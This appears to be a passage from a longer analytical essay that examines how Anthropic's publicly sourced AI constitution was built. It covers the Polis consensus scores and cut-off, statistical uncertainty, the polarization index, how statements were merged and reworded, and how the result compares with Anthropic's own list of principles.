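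Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off had no "true" reference point. They could, for example, have picked another threshold or matched the 58 principles instead of the 95 ideas. The Public constitution has 75 principles, so matching the 58 would have meant a higher cut-off and a shorter constitution.

The researchers could also have kept every statement and sampled each one during training in proportion to its score. This would have preserved differences in score that the cut-off discards, since a rule that scored 0.73 counts as much in the actual constitution as one that scored 0.96. But at least a quarter of the draws would have gone to statements too unpopular to pass the cut-off, because at most 137 of the 275 statements passed, none scored above 0.96, and the average over all 275 was 0.64. A compromise would be to apply the cut-off first and then weight the remaining statements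 by score, but their scores are so close that the top rule would be drawn only a third more often than the bottom one.

### How the scores were spread

The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The mean is lower than the median because some statements scored very low. Since the cut-off lies above the median, fewer than half of the statements passed.

The apparent selectivity depends on a small difference in support. If both groups agreed equally, the square root of a score would be the level of support in each. That level is 84% for the median statement and 85% for the cut-off. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, describes a high score as more likely to pick out options with 70–80% favourability across all groups. With two groups, that range corresponds to scores between 0.49 and 0.64. If the team had required a score equivalent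 to 80% support in both groups, more than half of the statements would have passed. The constitution's cut-off was therefore strict by the project's standard, and many of the statements that failed were popular.

Huang and colleagues conclude from these figures that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave. The figures show that most of the statements were popular, but they are less informative about how contentious the subject is, because each statement counts once and the participants and moderators determined which statements were included. The team merged similar statements only after scoring them, so the ten variations on objectivity and the dozen or so on truthfulness all count separately toward the median. If people had submitted a dozen versions of a rule about free speech instead, the median might have been much lower, even with the same participants holding the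 same opinions.

### How much chance there is near the cut-off

The scores are estimates from small samples, and the cut-off falls in a part of the range where this matters. Suppose that every statement had the average of about 139 votes, roughly 90 from Group A and 49 from Group B. If the voters on each statement are a random sample of their groups, the standard error of the score is approximately

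$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{p_B^2\,\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+p_A^2\,\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

where *p* is the agreement rate in a group and *n* its number of votes. For 85% agreement in both groups, this gives 0.054, so a 95% margin of error extends about 0.1 either way. A statement that scored 0.72 could plausibly have scored anything from 0.62 to 0.83 with a different draw of voters.

The median statement fell short of the cut-off by 0.023, which is less than half of one standard error. A rule that 88% of each group would support in a full vote would still have about a one-in-four chance of missing the cut-off, and one with 82% support in each group would have about a one-in-nine chance of getting in. The odds are uneven because the added one and two pull high estimates down a little. The rules at the top of the ranking are safe, since a score of 0.90 is nearly five standard errors above the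 cut-off.

Choosing the top statements from a noisy ranking also slightly overstates their support. Some statements near the cut-off got in because they happened to be shown to voters who agreed with them, so a second vote on the same constitution would probably find somewhat lower support for its lowest-scoring rules.

All this assumes that the votes were spread evenly, which they were not. Small and colleagues give the formula that determines how likely Polis is to show a statement next:

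$$\text{priority}=\left[P_{\text{agree}}\,(1-P_{\text{pass}})\,(1+E)\,\left(1+2^{\,3-N/5}\right)\right]^2$$

*E* measures how strongly the statement separates people on the opinion map, and *N* is the number of votes it has. The last term favours new statements. With no votes, a statement is 81 times as likely to be shown as an otherwise identical one with hundreds of votes, but after 40 votes this advantage has almost vanished. From then on, other things being equal, Polis shows a statement with 95% agreement 3.6 times as often as one with 50%.

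Statements near the cut-off are popular, so some may have had twice the average number of votes, which would reduce the margin of error from 0.1 to about 0.075. For a statement with half the average, it would be about 0.15. The published data include the actual vote counts, so anyone could calculate a margin of error for each statement and mark the principles whose place in the constitution is uncertain, which would be more informative than giving 0.723 to three decimal places.

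### The polarization index

Huang and colleagues back up their claim of broad agreement with a second measure, the polarization index (PI). It ignores the two groups and compares the number of Agree and Disagree votes among all participants:

$$\mathrm{PI}=1-\left|\frac{n_{\text{agree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}-\frac{n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right|$$

If 85% agree with a statement, 10% disagree and 5% pass, the index is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The index would also be 0.25 if 85% disagreed and 10% agreed, so a low value doesn't mean that people agreed with the statement. The index ranges from 0 for a unanimous vote in either direction to 1 for an even split between Agree and Disagree.

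If everybody passes on a statement, the shares for Agree and Disagree are both zero and the index is 1, the same value as when votes split evenly between Agree and Disagree. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculate an adjusted index, which multiplies the first one by the share of votes that are not passes. When everybody passes, the adjusted index is 0. For the vote of 85%, 10% and 5%, it is 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24.

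The median was 0.25 for the plain index and 0.23 for the adjusted one. If both medians described the same statement, about 8% of its voters would have passed, 84% agreed and 8% disagreed. Support of 84% in both groups would give a GAC of 0.70, which matches the median GAC, whereas the score would have been around 0.53 if all the dissenters had been in Group B. This reconstruction is rough because the three medians may belong to different statements, but the match suggests that the two groups voted much alike on a typical statement, which supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion better than either measure does alone.

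The polarization index doesn't take into account which group a vote came from, so it can't show by itself whether a statement divides the groups. Suppose Group A has 65% of the voters and Group B has 35%. If everyone in Group A agrees with a statement and everyone in Group B disagrees, the index is 0.70. It is also 0.70 if 65% of each group agrees and 35% disagrees, although the disagreement is then unrelated to group membership. GAC is 0 in the first case and 0.42 in the second.

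The difference can matter even for a statement that looks uncontroversial. A statement with an index of 0.25 and no passes has 87.5% agreement. If the dissenters are spread evenly over the groups, it scores 0.77 and enters the constitution. If they all belong to Group B, more than a third of that group disagrees and the score drops to 0.64. The simplest remedy would be to report the gap between the two groups' agreement rates alongside the index.

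### Whether this is majority rule

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who must interpret general language in cases nobody foresaw, and asks whose values should guide them when the rules leave room for judgment. One objection to letting the public vote on the principles is that the majority's values will govern everyone else.

Small and colleagues designed the score to help protect against the "tyranny of the majority". The Computational Democracy Project explains that one small, united group can keep a statement from scoring well even when all the other groups support it unanimously. In a simple majority vote, Group A could have adopted any rule it liked, since it held about 65% of the voters. A rule supported by 95% of Group A and 20% of Group B would have won with 69% of the vote, but its GAC is 0.19.

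Unlike ordinary majority rule, this process protects minorities, but only those that the clustering turns into a group. For example, a religious minority might make up a tenth of the participants and unanimously oppose a rule that everyone else supports. If its members' votes on the other statements spread them evenly over the two groups, the score is 0.81 and the rule passes despite their objections. If those votes place them all in Group B, the score is 0.71 and the rule fails.

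A minority can veto the majority's rules, but it cannot get a rule it needs if most other people are indifferent. For example, a rule that all of Group B and half of Group A want scores 0.50 and stays out. This is a serious limitation for a chatbot because leaving a rule out does not make the model neutral on the subject. The remaining principles and the rest of its training still determine how it behaves.

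The score also does not measure how much people care about a statement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted all principles equally, although some probably matter more to people than others. A mild preference among 86% of each group can therefore override strong objections from the other 14%. Small and colleagues plan to let participants mark a statement as important to them, which would at least make such cases visible.

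The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has since used the score in a tool that lets any community write a constitution for an AI model. CIP's *Community Models* contrasts the score with a rule under which 51% can overrule 49%, and says that only principles with high support in every group will be included. When the model answers a question, the tool has it draft a response, check the draft against the constitution and revise it. CIP tried it with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and a community of people returning to society after long prison terms.

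The tool's description gives no number for "high support", and the Anthropic experiment's cut-off would be a poor choice for a small community. Suppose that 30 people vote and five of them form a separate opinion group. If one of the five disagrees with a rule, the usual additions to the vote counts put that group's estimated agreement at 71%. Under a cut-off of 0.723, that one person could block a rule that the other 29 all support.

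## Statements that won broad agreement

The 75 principles of the Public constitution describe a decent and well-informed assistant that tells the truth, does no harm and leaves humans in charge. The table groups the principles by main theme. Many fit more than one theme, so another reader's counts would differ by a few. The last two columns give an original statement from each theme and that statement's group-aware consensus (GAC), calculated from the published vote data.

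| Theme | Principles | A statement participants voted on | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 21 | "The ai should not hurt humans" | 0.91 |
| Truth and accuracy | 11 | "The AI should tell the truth" | 0.91 |
| Respect and equal treatment | 10 | "AI should be respectful" | 0.89 |
| Plain helpfulness | 9 | "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" | 0.83 |
| Kindness and general goodness | 9 | "The AI should be kind" | 0.73 |
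| Human control over AI | 8 | "AI should never control humans" | 0.89 |
| Balance and objectivity | 6 | Always give balanced information covering "both sides of the political spectrum" | 0.73 |
| Accessibility for disabled people | 1 | "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities" | 0.85 |

Avoiding harm is by far the largest theme. Its principles cover harms ranging from torture, violence and self-harm to bullying, scams and being scary, and two are about obeying the law. Some repeat each other, such as the separate principles for choosing the "least toxic", the "least abusive or intrusive" and the "least nasty" response.

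Under the principles on truth, the model should not only be honest but also admit its flaws, avoid giving information it is not confident about, and present itself "as not having the definite answers to everything". Chatbots in 2023 were notorious for confidently stating falsehoods, and the participants, who had all been following news about AI, may well have had that in mind.

On the theme of balance, participants broadly agreed that the model should be "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic" and should acknowledge that a question can have more than one correct answer. The statement on political balance in the table cleared the 0.723 cut-off by only 0.01. The researchers' own seed statement about balancing both sides of controversial political issues scored 0.64 and missed the cut-off, although 80% of its voters agreed with it.

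Under the principles on human control, the model should give responses that respect human autonomy and are "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". One of these principles is that the model should not be "easily led astray from rules through tricks, such as claiming training mode".

### The order of the list

The principles are listed roughly in order of score, from highest to lowest, though neither Anthropic nor Huang and colleagues mention this. Fifteen principles that each come from a single statement can be checked against the vote data. Their scores fall with each step down the list, from 0.89 for the sixth principle to 0.725 for the 73rd.

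Merged principles are harder to rank because they have several source statements and no votes of their own. The principle against harming "the user or anyone else" is 57th, although one of its two sources scored 0.89, which alone would have put it in about tenth place. The order is also less precise than it looks, because the margin of error for a typical statement is about 0.1. The 28th and 29th principles, on being an educational tool and admitting flaws, have the same score to four decimal places.

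Three statements that scored above the cut-off have no counterpart in the constitution. The first, "AI should cite the sources of the information it is providing, when possible", scored 0.91, and 111 of its 117 voters agreed with it. The other two were that the AI should speak all languages (0.80) and that it should be "watched but be useful to everyone" (0.78).

Huang and colleagues say they left out statements that had low overall agreement or lacked consensus across the groups, but neither reason applies to these three. Perhaps the team dropped them because training on a constitution cannot teach a model new languages or ensure that people monitor it. The moderators had removed other statements for similar reasons. This explanation is less convincing for citing sources, because a grader can easily prefer an answer that names its sources, although it may not detect invented ones.

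### Merging similar statements

Three members of the team independently marked duplicate statements and combined similar ones, then settled their differences by discussion. They did this partly for fairness, because no participant saw all the statements. Several people could submit the same idea without knowing it, and an idea with ten versions would have had ten times the weight in training. As with the cut-off, the team also wanted to stay close to the length and density of the Standard constitution.

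The team disagreed about whether to keep the duplicates. In the blog post, Huang and colleagues write that keeping them would in some sense have "better preserved majority opinions", and that they are not sure they made the right trade-off. When many people independently think of the same rule, they may well care about it, and the GAC score does not otherwise reflect this. The ten statements on objectivity and lack of bias became four principles.

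The clearest example of merging concerns racism and sexism. Participants voted separately on these statements:

- "The AI should not say racist or sexist things"
- "AI should not encourage racism"
- "AI should not discriminate on race or sexual preference"

The researchers combined the three statements into one principle that favours the response that "least encourages racism or sexism, says racist or sexist things" or discriminates. The summary is sensible, but nobody voted on it. The researchers also added encouraging sexism, which none of the three statements mentions, though few people who agreed with all three would object to that.

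Support for a merged principle can also be lower than support for its parts. If 90% of people agree with each of three statements, the share who agree with all three can be from 70% to 90%. The share is probably close to 90% when the statements are as similar as these, because the same people tend to reject all of them. It could be lower for a principle that joins different ideas, such as the one about encouraging the common good, inspiring peaceful dialogue and helping communities flourish.

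Merging sometimes changed the scope of a rule. The statement about "both sides of the political spectrum" became part of a principle that requires "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". The broader wording came from two other statements, one about "all sides to a question or political disagreement" and one about every side of a situation. People who voted for political balance did not necessarily want the model to present all sides of a medical or historical question.

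The paper's appendix lists the statements behind each merged principle, but the row labelled "Diversity" contains a misprint. It repeats the next row's two statements about asking the user for clarification instead of giving the three behind the principle on accepting people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. The paper therefore doesn't show which statements this principle came from. Two likely sources in the vote data are the statements that the AI "needs to be understanding of different types of people" (0.81) and that it should encourage acceptance of "all religions and economic backgrounds" (0.76). The third presumably mentioned race, age or sexual orientation.

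### Turning a rule into a comparison

Participants voted on rules, but Constitutional AI needs instructions for choosing between two responses. The researchers therefore rewrote each statement to begin "Choose the response that...", or something close to it, and tried to change as little else as possible. Some examples:

| Statement | Principle |
|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful" | "most respectful" |
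| "Ai should not lie" | "as truthful as possible" |
| "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans" | less likely to "threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity" |
| "The AI should not feed itself with unbecoming or cheating behavior or habits" | "least likely to be unbecoming or cheating behavior or habits" |

(The pairing in the second row is an inference from the wording, and the principle in the third row has a second source.)

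In the last example, the original statement seems to be about what the AI learns from, but the principle is about what it writes. In the third, a rule about what the AI wants was changed to one about what it does, so the grader at least has something to look for in a response.

Rewording a statement as a comparison, even faithfully, turns a limit into a matter of degree. A rule against lying allows any answer that is not a lie, including a refusal to answer. The comparison makes the grader choose between two answers even when both are honest, and it always favors the one with more of the quality in question. Similarly, someone can agree that the AI should say it doesn't have definite answers to everything without wanting the answer with the strongest disclaimer. Participants voted on what the AI should not do, or should do at a minimum, but training required knowing which of two acceptable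 answers they would prefer.

Huang and colleagues considered a template that would have kept the public's wording: "Please choose the response that's most consistent with statement X". They rejected it because it departed from the style of a constitution they knew to work. The template would have prevented accidental changes of meaning like those in the table. The grader would still have had to choose between two acceptable answers, but its prompt would have included the actual limit that people voted for.

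### Compared with Anthropic's own list

Huang and colleagues estimate that the Public and Standard constitutions share roughly 50% of their concepts. They labelled each principle in both lists with one or two words, such as "objectivity", then looked for matches and discussed the doubtful cases. For example, they matched the public principle against sexual harassment with a Standard principle that asks for the response that is "least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". The figure is only a rough guide, since broader labels would have produced more overlap. Anthropic marks the overlapping principles in bold in its copy of the Public constitution, so readers can judge the matches.

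Some of the overlap comes from the seed statements. The team adapted seven of these from the Standard constitution, and five of the seven reached the Public one. The principle favouring the response that is "least threatening or aggressive" is worded identically in both. But if half of the 75 principles overlap, or about 37, the seeds can directly account for only a small part of the resemblance.

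Anthropic presents the public principle on misinformation and conspiracy theories as similar to its own, but wording close to Anthropic's did not win broad agreement. Anthropic's principle also covers "views commonly considered to be conspiracy theories", and the researchers put almost exactly that wording to the vote as a seed statement. It scored 0.51, far below the cut-off. The statement that passed, with 0.80, said that the AI should not "endorse misinformation nor expand conspiracy theories or violence". The published votes do not show why the scores differed, but people may have objected to letting common opinion decide what counts as a conspiracy theory.

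According to Huang and colleagues, the Public constitution also differs from the Standard one in four general ways:

- **It puts more weight on objectivity and impartiality.** This is the clearest difference. Six public principles are mainly about balance or objectivity, while the Standard constitution contains none that asks for all sides of an issue.
- **It puts more weight on accessibility.** The evidence is thinner here, since only one principle mentions disability. The researchers also count the principle that asks for clear and concise answers. But the Standard constitution has no principle specifically about disabled people, and the three statements behind the public one all scored between 0.83 and 0.87.
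- **It more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid.** About 30 of the 75 public principles are prohibitions, against at least 32 of the 58 Standard ones. The rewording contributed a little to this, for example if "should not lie" became "as truthful as possible".
- **It is largely "self-generated"**, meaning that it does not draw on existing documents. The researchers note one exception, a close copy of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics. At least two more, on human rights and on torture, go back through the seed statements to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

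Only the Public constitution includes principles about being creative, asking for clarification, promoting good mental health and sending users to other sources. The Standard constitution has much more about what an AI might want for itself. Most of its last 15 principles concern motives such as self-preservation, self-replication, power and a lasting identity. The Public constitution covers this in only a few places, including a principle about choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

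For several subjects that appear in the Standard constitution but not in the Public constitution, participants voted on a related statement and most of them agreed with it. The public may therefore have cared about a subject even if the Public constitution omits it.

| Subject | Standard principles | Related statement in the vote | Agree | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western or poorer countries | 4 | Respect non-Western perspectives | 84% | 0.69 |
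| Suitability for children | 1 | Censor certain topics if children are involved | 82% | 0.67 |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | 3 | Do not appear to give official professional advice | 81% | 0.66 |
| Obedience | 1 | Be obedient to the user | 72% | 0.53 |
| Human-like identity | 6 | Do not act as if it has a human identity | 70% | 0.48 |

A slightly lower cut-off would have brought the first three statements into the Public constitution, so the constitutions differ less on these subjects than their contents suggest. The last two statements were further from the cut-off. Participants do seem less concerned about human-like identity than Anthropic was, although under the Public constitution the model should identify itself as an AI.

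### Principles that almost nobody could oppose

Some principles have very little content. The fourth on the list favours the response that "has the most good qualities", and others favour the "most worthwhile" or the "most acceptable" one. It is hard to see what a person who disagreed with these would want instead. Support for a principle reveals something about its supporters' values if a reasonable person could prefer an answer that the principle counts against. It is easy to imagine such a person for the principle about "all sides of a situation". If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, many people would want the scientific consensus without equal time for the other side, and the principle counts against that answer.

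The phrase "most acceptable" fails the test because each voter decides what is acceptable. Two people with opposite views on how a chatbot should discuss abortion can both agree with the statement while having different answers in mind. Their agreement shows that they want the AI to behave well by their own standards, which was already clear. People also tend to agree with whatever statement they see, and this one is too vague to give them a reason not to.

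When a principle is vague, the grader model used in training has to rely on what it has already learned about good qualities, which depends on its training data and the company that trained it. The Public constitution was supposed to reduce the developer's influence over the model's values, but a principle like this one restores some of that influence.

Each vague principle that counted towards the 95 ideas also kept out one from further down the ranking. The statement that the AI should "know and respect all religions" is much more specific than "most worthwhile", but it scored 0.722 and just missed the cut-off. It would have been among the first included if vague principles had been dropped.

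Only a handful of the 75 principles are this empty. Many more, including those on fairness, respect and avoiding harm, are clear in some cases and disputed in others. Everyone can name an obviously disrespectful answer, but some people find it disrespectful when a chatbot corrects a user's grammar, and others find it helpful. Support for these principles is good evidence that people reject the clear violations, but little evidence of what they want in the disputed cases, where a chatbot most needs guidance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that people may agree on a principle in general and disagree about how to apply it.

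Other rules are specific, but their popularity was predictable. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to endorse torture, and the statement against it scored 0.84. It is a good principle to train on, because a grader can recognise a violation. Support for admitting flaws, or for giving information only when confident, is much stronger evidence of common ground between people who otherwise disagree, because those rules can make a chatbot less fluent and less willing to answer.

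*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on OpenAI's programme for public input on AI, describes a project that avoided seeking consensus. The Recursive Public, led by the British think tank Chatham House and the Taiwanese consultation group vTaiwan, started from the concern that too much emphasis on consensus could hide the variety of opinions. It used language models to group statements by theme and displayed them all in a coloured diagram. Such a diagram is of little direct use for writing a constitution, but vTaiwan uses statements as a starting point for in-person negotiations, where two people who both want "acceptable" answers would soon find out whether they mean the same thing by the word.

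Huang and colleagues suggest that future experiments ask for principles at several levels of detail, or have participants judge how a model behaves in particular cases. The second idea could be tried on the existing constitution by showing participants two answers to the same question, one more balanced and the other more direct, and having them choose one, as the grader does. If members of both opinion groups picked the same answer most of the time, their agreement on the principle would be much more meaningful.

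## Statements that were rejected or split the groups

More than half of the 275 statements missed the cut-off for the Public constitution. Huang and colleagues say they left statements out because of low overall agreement or a lack of consensus across the two opinion groups, and they list six examples. When both groups reject a statement, people agree that it would be a bad rule, but when only one group accepts it, somebody will have grounds to object however the chatbot behaves.

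The list has no percentages, and a statement can be both unpopular overall and divisive. For example, if 20% of Group A and 80% of Group B agreed with a statement, overall agreement would be only 41% because Group A is larger. The statement would look unpopular even though it split the groups sharply.

### Four statements with little support

Huang and colleagues give these examples of low overall agreement:

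- "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI"
- "AI should not give advice"
- "AI should be an ordained minister"
- "AI should have emotion"

DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, and covers efforts to include groups that institutions have tended to leave out. Low support for a ban on DEI principles doesn't show that participants wanted them in the training, because people who didn't care or didn't recognise the abbreviation could have withheld their agreement along with those who favoured DEI. The researchers spell out the term in square brackets, which suggests that participants saw only the abbreviation. Of the four examples, this one is the most likely to conceal a split, since DEI was already a partisan subject in the United States in 2023.

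The statement about advice makes more sense alongside a seed statement that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice. Of those who voted on the seed statement, 81% agreed. Participants apparently wanted advice, but not from a chatbot that acted as their doctor or lawyer. Anthropic made nearly the same distinction in its Standard constitution, which discourages medical, legal and financial advice but allows general questions on those subjects. The Public constitution doesn't make this distinction, because the seed statement missed the cut-off and the researchers did not turn rejected statements into principles.

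"AI should have emotion" could be about whether AI should have feelings or about how it should talk. People might disagree with it because they think software can't feel anything, or because they worry that it could. Neither group necessarily wants AI to sound cold, and the Public constitution does favour the "most friendly" response. The statement about the ordained minister reads like a joke. If nearly everybody disagreed with it, its polarization index is low, and it counts as a small piece of evidence that participants agreed with each other.

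Groups can also reach consensus by rejecting a statement. If 90% of each group disagreed that AI should have emotion, that would be stronger agreement than many of the 75 principles have, but only Agree votes raise a statement's GAC score. The researchers could have multiplied the two groups' Disagree rates, as GAC does with Agree rates, and turned the highest-ranked statements into prohibitions. This would work well for the statement about emotion but less well for "should not give advice", because the opposite is that the AI *may* give advice, and a permission is hard to phrase as "Choose the response that...".

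### Two priorities that divided the groups

Only two of the listed examples lacked consensus across the groups. One was that the AI should put "the collective or common good over individual preferences or rights", and the other was that it should put "personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare".

A voter could easily reject both of these statements, even though they look like opposites. Someone who supports a quarantine during an epidemic but opposes a tax on sugary drinks might want the AI to judge case by case. Someone else might think that a chatbot should answer the question and keep out of political philosophy. The statements are contraries, meaning that they can't both hold as general rules when liberty and welfare conflict, but both can be wrong.

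The wording also makes it possible to agree with both statements. The statement on the common good groups preferences with rights, although giving up loud music at night is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a fair trial. The statement on liberty adds personal responsibility, which many people who care about the common good also value. A voter who thought of noise when reading the first and of paying one's own debts when reading the second could agree with both.

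The votes therefore don't show that one group was collectivist and the other individualist. To test this, one could take everyone who voted on both statements and count the four combinations of Agree and Disagree. If most people accepted one statement and rejected the other, the public is divided over which value should take priority. If many rejected both, they object to giving a chatbot any general ranking, and a rule against such rankings might have passed.

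Huang and colleagues call the pair "conflicting public statements", but both were seed statements that the researchers wrote and tagged in advance as potentially controversial. The split is evidence that participants could disagree, but it concerns an old political argument that the researchers introduced. Statements that participants wrote themselves and then divided over would be better evidence of what the public finds contentious about chatbots.

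### How the 21 seeds fared

Nine of the 21 seeds have a close counterpart in the Public constitution. According to those nine seeds, the AI should be as helpful as possible, be confident of the information it gives, and respect equality and human rights. It should also avoid racism and sexism, threats, harm, cruelty and danger to humanity. The table compares the researchers' overlapping tags with the published constitution.

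| Tag | Seeds | Close counterpart in the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Rights or respect | 3 | 3 |
| Inspired by the Standard constitution | 7 | 5 |
| Avoids undesired behaviour | 9 | 6 |
| Existential risk | 3 | 2 |
| Promotes desired behaviour | 11 | 3 |
| Specific to language models | 4 | 1 |
| Potentially controversial | 8 | 0 |

None of the eight seed statements tagged as controversial passed, while nine of the other 13 did. If the nine successes had fallen at random, the chance of all eight failing would be about 1 in 400, so the researchers were good at guessing what would fail. Seed statements that promote a behaviour did poorly mostly because six of those 11 were also tagged as controversial. Among the statements without that tag, three of the five that promote a behaviour passed, compared with six of the eight prohibitions.

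But a seed's absence from the constitution doesn't show that it divided people. Five of the 12 absent seeds can be checked for a split using the published vote data. If both groups agreed with a statement at the same rate, its GAC would be roughly the square of its overall agreement rate. A split between the groups would normally push the score well away from that value.

| Seed | Agree overall | Expected GAC if the groups voted alike | Actual GAC |
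|---|---|---|---|
| Respect non-Western perspectives | 84% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Do not appear to give official professional advice | 81% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Balance both sides of controversial political issues | 80% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Be obedient to the user | 72% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Do not act as if it has a human identity | 70% | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The actual scores are within 0.02 of the expected ones, so the two groups evidently voted much alike on all five seed statements. Most people in both groups agreed with these statements, which were therefore neither rejected nor divisive. They failed because the cut-off required about 85% support in each group, and "low overall agreement" is a loose description of 84%.

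### The eight controversial seeds

Of the eight seeds, only the one about non-Western perspectives appears in the table above. It was popular and missed the cutoff by about 0.03, well within the margin of error for a typical statement. The seed against endorsing conspiracy theories did worse, with a score of 0.51, which corresponds to about 71% support in each group if the groups voted alike. A differently worded principle on the same subject did make it into the constitution.

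Huang and colleagues identify the seed statements on the common good and on liberty as divisive. The constitution shows only that the other four missed the cut-off. Without the votes on those four, one can only look at what people would have had to accept to agree with them.

The seed statement on marginalised communities was that the AI should "prioritize" their needs. Some people may have objected to putting anyone first. Others may have wondered what prioritizing would mean for a chatbot, which usually serves one user at a time.

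The seed statement on historical injustice said that the AI should "actively address and rectify" past injustices as well as systemic biases "in its decision-making algorithms". A voter could want unbiased algorithms without believing that a chatbot can rectify past injustices, but could cast only one vote on both. "Decision-making algorithms" also suggests software that approves loans or screens job applicants more than an assistant that writes essays.

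Under the seed statement on free speech, the AI should refuse to censor "even when confronted with potentially harmful or offensive content". The wording was unusually fair because voters could see the rule's downside. Openness in general did better, and the constitution favours a response that goes along with the conversation "without filter", although that principle was only narrowly included.

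The most surprising absence is "The AI should act in support of democracy", since it involves no obvious tradeoff or group that would lose out. Perhaps some participants wanted a chatbot to stay out of politics altogether, or worried about who would decide what supports democracy. The statement might also have narrowly missed the cutoff, with 84% agreement for example. Its absence is therefore not evidence that Americans opposed democratic AI.

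### Equal treatment passed, priority did not

Several statements that missed the cut-off gave one group or value priority over others. A comparison with Anthropic's published list shows that the Public constitution contains related principles without that priority.

| Subject | In the constitution | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Common good | Encourage the common good | Put it ahead of individual preferences or rights |
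| Freedom | Respect the human right to freedom | Put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare |
| Disadvantaged groups | Treat everyone equally well | Put the needs of marginalised communities first |
| Open conversation | Go along with questions "without filter" | Protect speech even if it may be harmful or offensive |

The rows on the common good and freedom are the best evidence that people can share a value but disagree about its priority. People broadly supported both values, but did not agree on statements whose main change was to rank either value above another. The result doesn't obviously favour one political side, since the rule to put marginalised communities first and the rule against training on DEI principles both failed.

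Disability is a partial exception, since the constitution asks for responses that are "accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Participants may have been willing to help particular groups as long as this didn't disadvantage anyone else. Making an answer easier for a blind person to use has no such effect, whereas putting some people's needs first implies that others must wait.

Participants did accept some principles that set priorities. The principles on human control put people ahead of AI systems. Under the principle on unlawful acts, the grader model used in training should not choose responses that help with such acts, which puts the law ahead of what the user wants. The principle on confidence in information puts accuracy ahead of a full answer. The disputed statements mostly put one group of people, or one political value, ahead of another.

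The evidence for even this narrower pattern is weak. The researchers wrote all the failed statements in the table, and a gentler version might have passed. A vote on "The AI should pay attention to the needs of marginalised communities" would test whether participants objected to the group or to the word "prioritize". Length is a less likely explanation, since the eight controversial seed statements average 13 words and the nine successful ones average 11.

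*Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022) provides a test from outside the experiment, using online votes on proposals from the 2022 presidential elections in France and Brazil. In France, one proposal called for specific health policies for women, LGBTQIA+ people, disabled people and other vulnerable groups. It won 58.4% of its comparisons with other proposals among participants who placed themselves on the left and 20.7% among those on the right.

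That gap of nearly 38 percentage points over help for particular groups fits the pattern. A win percentage also measures priority directly. Someone on the right might approve of the policy and still prefer the alternatives, much as a supporter of equal treatment might vote against putting one community first. But these were French voters choosing government policies, which cost money, and the proposal combined disabled people with groups that may be more contentious. The result supports the idea that such priorities tend to divide people politically, but it doesn't show that they did so in the American vote.

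In the French results, splitting participants into left and right produced more disagreement than splitting them by sex, geography, age or education. The American sample matched the country on three of those four traits, but not necessarily on party. If the French pattern holds in the United States, the researchers did not control for a trait that matters more to these disputes than any of those four.

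### Disputes that may not show up in the scores

The moderators removed statements that they considered hateful or offensive. People disagree about which remarks on religion or immigration are hateful, so this criterion could have removed some of the most divisive material. Keeping a slur that everybody would have rejected would have lowered the average GAC without adding a dispute, whereas keeping a harsh rule that half the public likes would have added one. The surviving statement about DEI suggests that the moderators didn't exclude political subjects altogether.

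Moderation can keep a dispute out of the results, as one removed statement shows. Huang and colleagues quote the statement in their blog post. It proposed keeping AI from people with a criminal record and also setting it up to limit illegal uses. The ban would probably have been contentious, but the limit on illegal uses resembles a principle that passed. The moderators reworded other statements and could have kept the part about illegal uses, but they removed the whole statement. Huang and colleagues list the removal as an example of a subjective judgment call and give no specific reason.

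Huang and colleagues also did not analyse which statements people tended to pass on, citing the limited scope of their work. That analysis would help to separate opposition from confusion. For example, two statements that 60% of each group agree with would both have a GAC of about 0.36, even if 35% disagree and 5% pass on the first, while 10% disagree and 30% pass on the second. Rewording the first is unlikely to remove the opposition to it, but a clearer version of the second might do much better because many voters are undecided.

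The polarization index would distinguish the two cases, at 0.75 and 0.50, and the version adjusted for passes would separate them further, at 0.71 and 0.35. Among the seed statements, the one on historical injustice and algorithms is a likely candidate for a high share of passes. The medians of the two indices are close, which suggests that the typical statement had few passes, but a handful of statements could still have confused people.

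### What happens when a constitution leaves a dispute out

Leaving out a divisive statement avoids imposing a rule that one side dislikes, but the model still has to answer questions on the subject, and the remaining principles can favour one side. Suppose the manager of a food bank asks how to distribute scarce supplies. The model could suggest serving the most disadvantaged families first or giving everyone equal shares. The principle about "treating everyone equally well" seems to favour equal shares, although it could also mean giving more to those with less. A principle on marginalised communities would have supported serving the most disadvantaged first. Since only the equality principle is in the constitution, training gives that side of the argument more weight, even if the vote on the other statement was close.

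The constitution supports both the common good and individual liberty but gives no guidance on what to do when they conflict. A compromise would have to address that conflict. It could, for example, ask the AI to explain the strongest reasons on each side and leave the choice to the user, or to give more weight to liberty when the only person at risk is the one deciding. Participants could have proposed either of these, but Polis didn't prompt them to, and nobody asked them to rewrite the most divisive statements so that both groups could accept them.

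*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process that did try to write policies for divisive subjects. One of its guidelines, on vaccines, gives medical journals priority when they contradict information from pharmaceutical companies. Overall support for the three policies was between 75% and 81%. "Bridging support", the lowest level of support in any of the demographic groups measured, was between 70% and 75%. The groups were based on age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, so people with different politics could support rules on a contentious subject, including a rule that ranks one source above another.

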